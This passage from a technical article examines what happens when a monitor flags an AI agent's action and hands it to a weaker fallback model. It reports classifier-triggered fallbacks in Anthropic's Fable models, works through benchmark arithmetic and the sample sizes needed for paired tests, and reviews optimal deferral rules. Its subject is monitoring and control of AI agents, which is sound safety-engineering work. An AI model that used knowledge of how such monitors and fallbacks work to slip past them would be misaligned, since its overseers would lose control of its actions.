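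Broad averages can hide both effects. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, while Anthropic found one in fewer than 5% of users' sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect can still be very large for somebody whose work often triggers the flags.

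### Fallback in later models

Anthropic has kept the arrangement for its newer models, with changes to what triggers it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences trigger a fallback in Fable 5 but not in Claude Opus 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI tested it with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

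The response to a flag depends on how people reach the model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's apps automatically passed a flagged request to the latest Opus model and told the user. Software using the standard API received a refusal with a reason, and its developer could send the request to another model or have Anthropic's servers do so. Some other interfaces always passed flagged requests to another model.

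Sending only the flagged request to the weaker model is closer to deferral than to handover. But an agent usually sends its whole history with each new request. If the material that triggered the classifier stays in that history, it may trigger the classifier again on the next request, and the weaker model may end up doing most of the remaining work.

Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 make it possible to calculate how the fallback models did on the tasks they received.

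| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with a fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score if fallback tasks count as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Success on tasks with a fallback | 16 of 23 (70%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Success on all other tasks | 211 of 244 (86%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

The last two rows follow from the published scores. On both benchmarks, failure rates were much higher on tasks with a fallback than on the others. This doesn't prove that the fallback caused the failures, because Fable 5.1 might have failed the same tasks. Mythos 5 provides a comparison without the classifiers for Fable 5, but Vals AI had no such version of Fable 5.1. The two Opus models failed about 30% of the flagged Terminal-Bench tasks and 84% of the flagged SRE Bench tasks. Handing these tasks over lowered the error rate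 only if Fable 5.1 would have failed more of them.

The fallback still saved work that a refusal would have discarded, including more than half of the SRE Bench successes. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* recommends a fallback for this reason. On most of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40% of these interrupted runs, the model had opened a file of biological data, so the data may have triggered the classifier. A model that took over at that point would inherit a short record, quite possibly with no mistakes to correct.

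## How to test whether deferral helps in a given system

Vals AI couldn't test what Fable 5.1 itself would have done on the flagged tasks, but a developer can compare the stronger and weaker models in their own system. They need the stronger model's flagged proposal, the weaker model's proposal from the same point, and a fair way to grade both.

### Running both models from the same state

The test starts with a random sample of actions that the monitor flagged in ordinary use, since a test set full of planted mistakes would make deferral look too good. For each action, the developer restores a sandboxed copy of the environment as it was just before the action, runs the stronger model's proposal and records what changed. The developer then resets the copy and does the same with the weaker model's proposal. In the migration case, the copy would need a stand-in for the production database so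 that a grader could see whether either command wiped it. Graders then judge the effects of each proposal without knowing which model made it.

The stronger model's proposal has to be the one the monitor flagged, because a new proposal would test a retry instead. The developer can add retries as another arm. The weaker model's proposal may vary between attempts, so several attempts per flag give a steadier estimate. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models continue three times from an identical history in each of five tasks. In four of the five, two attempts succeeded and one failed.

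A developer choosing between weaker models should also compare them on flagged actions, not on their average scores. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make this point in *Fail Fast, or Ask* about human experts who take over a model's difficult questions. They call the expert's extra errors on such questions "accuracy drag" and suggest leaving routine questions out of an exam for choosing experts.

Once both proposals have grades, each flag belongs in one of four cells. These are the counts for the weaker model that raised total errors from 100 to 109 in the earlier example:

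| 105 flagged actions | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wrong | 9 (repairs) | 51 |
| Stronger model right | 27 | 18 (breakages) |

### How many flags the test needs

Only the 27 flags on which exactly one model was right affect the comparison. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, the gap between them would have a standard error of √27, or about 5.2. The observed gap of 9 is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 error fewer with deferral to 19 more.

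For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the expected gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives a formula for the sample size:

flags needed ≈ 7.85 × (repair share + breakage share) / (repair share − breakage share)²

Here the shares are 9/105 and 18/105, so the test needs roughly 275 flags. If the monitor flags 10.5% of actions, as in the example, collecting that many takes about 2,600 actions. If it flagged only 0.4%, collecting them would take nearly 69,000.

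Detecting a large difference takes far fewer flags. The weaker model that errs on 25% of flagged cases makes about 45 repairs and 11 breakages in 105 flags, and a sample of about 40 flags would be enough to detect that difference. Grading both models on the same flags also greatly reduces the number needed. If the developer graded each model on a different set, detecting the difference between 60 and 69 errors in 105 would take about 500 flags per model.

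These figures apply only if flags are independent, but several flags from one task often share a cause. If each task produced five flags whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need 1.8 times as many flags, or about 495.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, ran a similar comparison on a simpler task. Two models read reports of clinical trials and classified each result as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. The first model, which Li had trained for the task, got 92.7% of 1,218 questions right. The fallback, Gemma 4 31B, is much larger but had no such training, and got 87.5% right. Deferring every question to the fallback would have corrected 37 of the first model's wrong answers and replaced 100 of its right answers with wrong ones.

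Deferring the 121 answers the first model was least confident in lowered the total from 89 errors to 81, but also deferring the next 122 raised it to 101. Li gives no confidence interval for the reduction of 8 errors and doesn't claim an improvement. By the calculation above, that reduction would be statistically significant only if no more than 16 of the 121 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

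A real loss can fail to reach statistical significance. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small Claude model marked students' work and passed doubtful cases to a large one. The pair scored 0.017 lower than the large model alone on kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The interval for that difference ran from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005, which includes zero. A developer should therefore decide beforehand how large a rise in errors would be unacceptable, and keep testing until the interval excludes a rise that large.

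### Why whole tasks need a test too

Like the formula for the new error rate, the paired test counts only the immediate effect of each replacement. *AgentRouter* (2026) points out that the quality of a run isn't the sum of separate scores for its steps. For instance, if the stronger model would have corrected its own mistake two steps later, repairing that mistake gained nothing.

Step scores can differ widely from task results, as Yang and colleagues found. They took successful runs by strong models, replaced one step at a time with a cheaper model's output, and ran each task to the end to find the cheapest type of model that still succeeded. Their offline score counts a run as failed if a router, a program that chooses a model for each step, ever picks too weak a model. By that score, a router called UncommonRoute failed 39 of 40 programming tasks. When they ran it live on 100 other programming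 tasks, it solved 73, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The tasks differed, but many of the choices scored as too weak were probably harmless. The score can also miss failures, because two replacements that each work alone may fail together.

Comparing past tasks that involved deferral with tasks that didn't would be misleading, because tasks with flags are probably harder. Zellinger and Thomson describe the same problem in hospitals, where only the sickest patients get the strongest medicine, so a naive analysis makes the medicine look deadly. Randomly assigning tasks to run with or without deferral removes this problem.

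When a task raises its first flag, the software can choose at random whether to defer all of that task's flagged actions or let them all run. Waiting for the first flag leaves out tasks without flags, which deferral can't affect and which would only add noise. Choosing again at each flag wouldn't work as well, because an early replacement changes the later steps and nobody could tell which choice caused the final result. If the flagged actions are too dangerous to run, the developer has to run the test in a sandbox or compare deferral with human review.

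This test would need about 1,250 tasks in each group to detect, with 80% power, that deferral lowered the failure rate of flagged tasks from 30% to 25%. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take about 290 in each group. It therefore makes sense to run the paired test first and test whole tasks only if repairs outnumber breakages. If the developer can save and restore the full environment, running each task from its first flag both with and without deferral usually requires fewer tasks.

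### The best rule for a single case

An average over all flags can conceal cases in which the weaker model is the better choice. Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out which inputs a system should pass from a first model to a second. They proved that the best rule is to defer when:

(chance that the second model is right) − (chance that the first model is right) > *c*

Both chances refer to this input, and *c* is the cost of using the second model. If only errors matter, *c* is zero. Deferring an input changes the expected number of errors by the first model's chance of being right minus the second's. The total is therefore lowest when the system defers exactly the inputs on which the second model is more likely to be right. A wrong choice raises the expected number of errors by the difference between the two chances, which is small in close cases.

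Most systems use a simpler rule and defer when the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this rule does as well as the best rule at every deferral rate if confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being right. The orders match when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input, as a nearly perfect expert would be. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the order can reverse when the second model is weaker.

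| Flagged action | Stronger model right | Weaker model right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder name in a clean-up command | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Change to a configuration file | 45% | 50% | +5 points |
| Migration across several tables | 30% | 10% | −20 points |

A rule that uses only the stronger model's confidence would defer the migration first, which is the one action it should keep.

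Jitkrittum and colleagues call this failure the specialist case, in which the second model does well on only some inputs. Their first model was a small image classifier trained on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and their second was a larger network trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. The confidence rule sent the second model difficult pictures of all kinds, including ones it had hardly learned to recognise. A weaker language model resembles this specialist, but the inputs it handles well are easy steps, and a monitor tends to send it hard ones.

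They describe two other ways deferral can fail. If the correct labels are partly random, neither model can do well on those inputs, so deferring them doesn't help. A user's vague request may have the same effect on an agent. If live inputs differ from the training data, the first model's confidence may no longer show where it makes mistakes.

To avoid these failures, they trained a rule on the observed difference between the models. Each held-out example scores +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this score from the first model's output, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds *c*. For an agent, the paired test provides these scores, with each repair counted as +1 and each breakage as −1.

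In their 2023 experiments, the trained rules did little better than confidence when the second model had learned from all the pictures. They had a clearer advantage when it had seen few pictures other than dogs, and in tests with random labels or a changed mix of categories. But the rule sometimes overfitted, doing well on its training examples and poorly on new ones, even though it was a tiny network trained on 10,000 images. A paired test with 275 flags would yield only about 70 nonzero scores, far too few to train such a network reliably. In Li's comparison, too, a trained rule did no better than confidence. Li notes that the rule had little to learn from because there were few answers on which only one model was right.

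### What later work adds

Later research has mostly studied deferral from a weaker model to a stronger one. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) expresses the error of such a system using two covariances, which measure how closely the decision to defer tracks each model's errors. The second model's covariance is usually small enough to ignore when that model is larger, but may not be when it is weaker. In the example with 105 flags, flagging actions at random would give about 116 errors in total. The monitor removes about 50 of these by picking out the stronger model's mistakes, but the weaker model does worse than usual on the flagged actions, which adds back about 43 errors and leaves 109.

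Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extend the best rule to systems that can draw several answers from the first model in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*. They also estimate the difference between the models without knowing the right answers, which would be useful for agents because their individual steps are hard to grade. Their score is the chance that the second model disagrees with the first model's answer, minus the chance that two of the second model's answers disagree with each other. On two sets of agent tasks, choosing steps by predicted disagreement worked better than the other methods that needed no right answers.

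The estimate is accurate only if the second model's answers are close to the truth, so it is unsafe to use when deferring to a weaker model. Suppose the stronger model gives the correct local address for the shadow database, and the weaker model gives the production address nine times in ten. The two models disagree 90% of the time, and the weaker model's own answers seldom differ from each other, so the score would be about 0.7. That score would strongly favor deferring, even though the weaker model is usually wrong. A developer who defers to a weaker model therefore still has to grade the answers for correctness.

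*TACIT-Switch* (2026) trains its rule for switching models on paired runs of the same tasks. *SWE-Router* (2026) argues that the task description alone is often not enough to predict which model will succeed, so its router uses part of the run before choosing one. A rule for deferring flagged actions should likewise use the agent's history as well as the user's request.

### Deferring only some kinds of action

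A developer with a few hundred graded flags can approximate the best rule with a short list of the kinds of action to defer. To make the list, the developer sorts the flags by something the software can detect in advance, such as the type of command or the check that fired, and counts repairs and breakages for each kind. The sorting can be rough. In the three-level example, deferring only the easy and medium flags lowered total errors, even though deferring all of the flags didn't.

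Suppose 30 of the 105 flags concern file paths, and the weaker model makes 7 repairs and 2 breakages on them. On the other 75, it makes 2 repairs and 16 breakages. Deferring only the path flags would lower total errors from 100 to 95, while deferring all the flags would raise them to 109. But a gap of 7 to 2 could easily be chance, and confirming one of that size would take about 85 path flags. These should be new flags, because the kind that looks best in one sample often does so by chance. Even if the models were equally good on ten kinds of action, the weaker model would have about a 22% chance of showing a significant advantage on at least one.

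*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers some evidence that whether deferral helps depends on the kind of case. The most accurate of several models checked for false or unsupported statements and passed its least confident cases to less accurate models. For three types of statement, accuracy was highest when 20% to 30% of cases were deferred, but for another type, every amount of deferral tested lowered accuracy. The best settings come from a search over 36 combinations, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new data.

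Yang and colleagues also found that the two cheapest of their four model classes were enough for about 99% of tool calls and 98% of summaries and answers, but only 50% of steps that edited code and 28% of steps that tested or debugged it. These steps came from successful runs, not from flagged actions, and the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. Some coding agents already divide work this way to save money. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes one, Aider, that uses a weaker model to write summaries and commit messages.

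Asking a model which steps are easy is a poor substitute for testing. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 choose a class of model for each step in their programming tasks. It chose the strongest class for only 7 of the 147 steps that had needed it.

The list also goes out of date whenever either model, the monitor or its threshold changes. Li's two versions of the first model show that a small change can be enough. With the more accurate version, deferring the least confident 10% of answers to Gemma added 14 errors, while with the slightly less accurate one it removed 8. Chance may explain part of that reversal, and the two versions also read inputs of different lengths. Li tested the more accurate version first and decided against deferral before training the other. Because the software records both proposals whenever it defers, a developer can keep grading a small random sample of them.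 For kinds of action that the system no longer defers, the developer has to request the weaker model's proposal now and then, without running it outside the sandbox, to check whether the weaker model has become the better choice.
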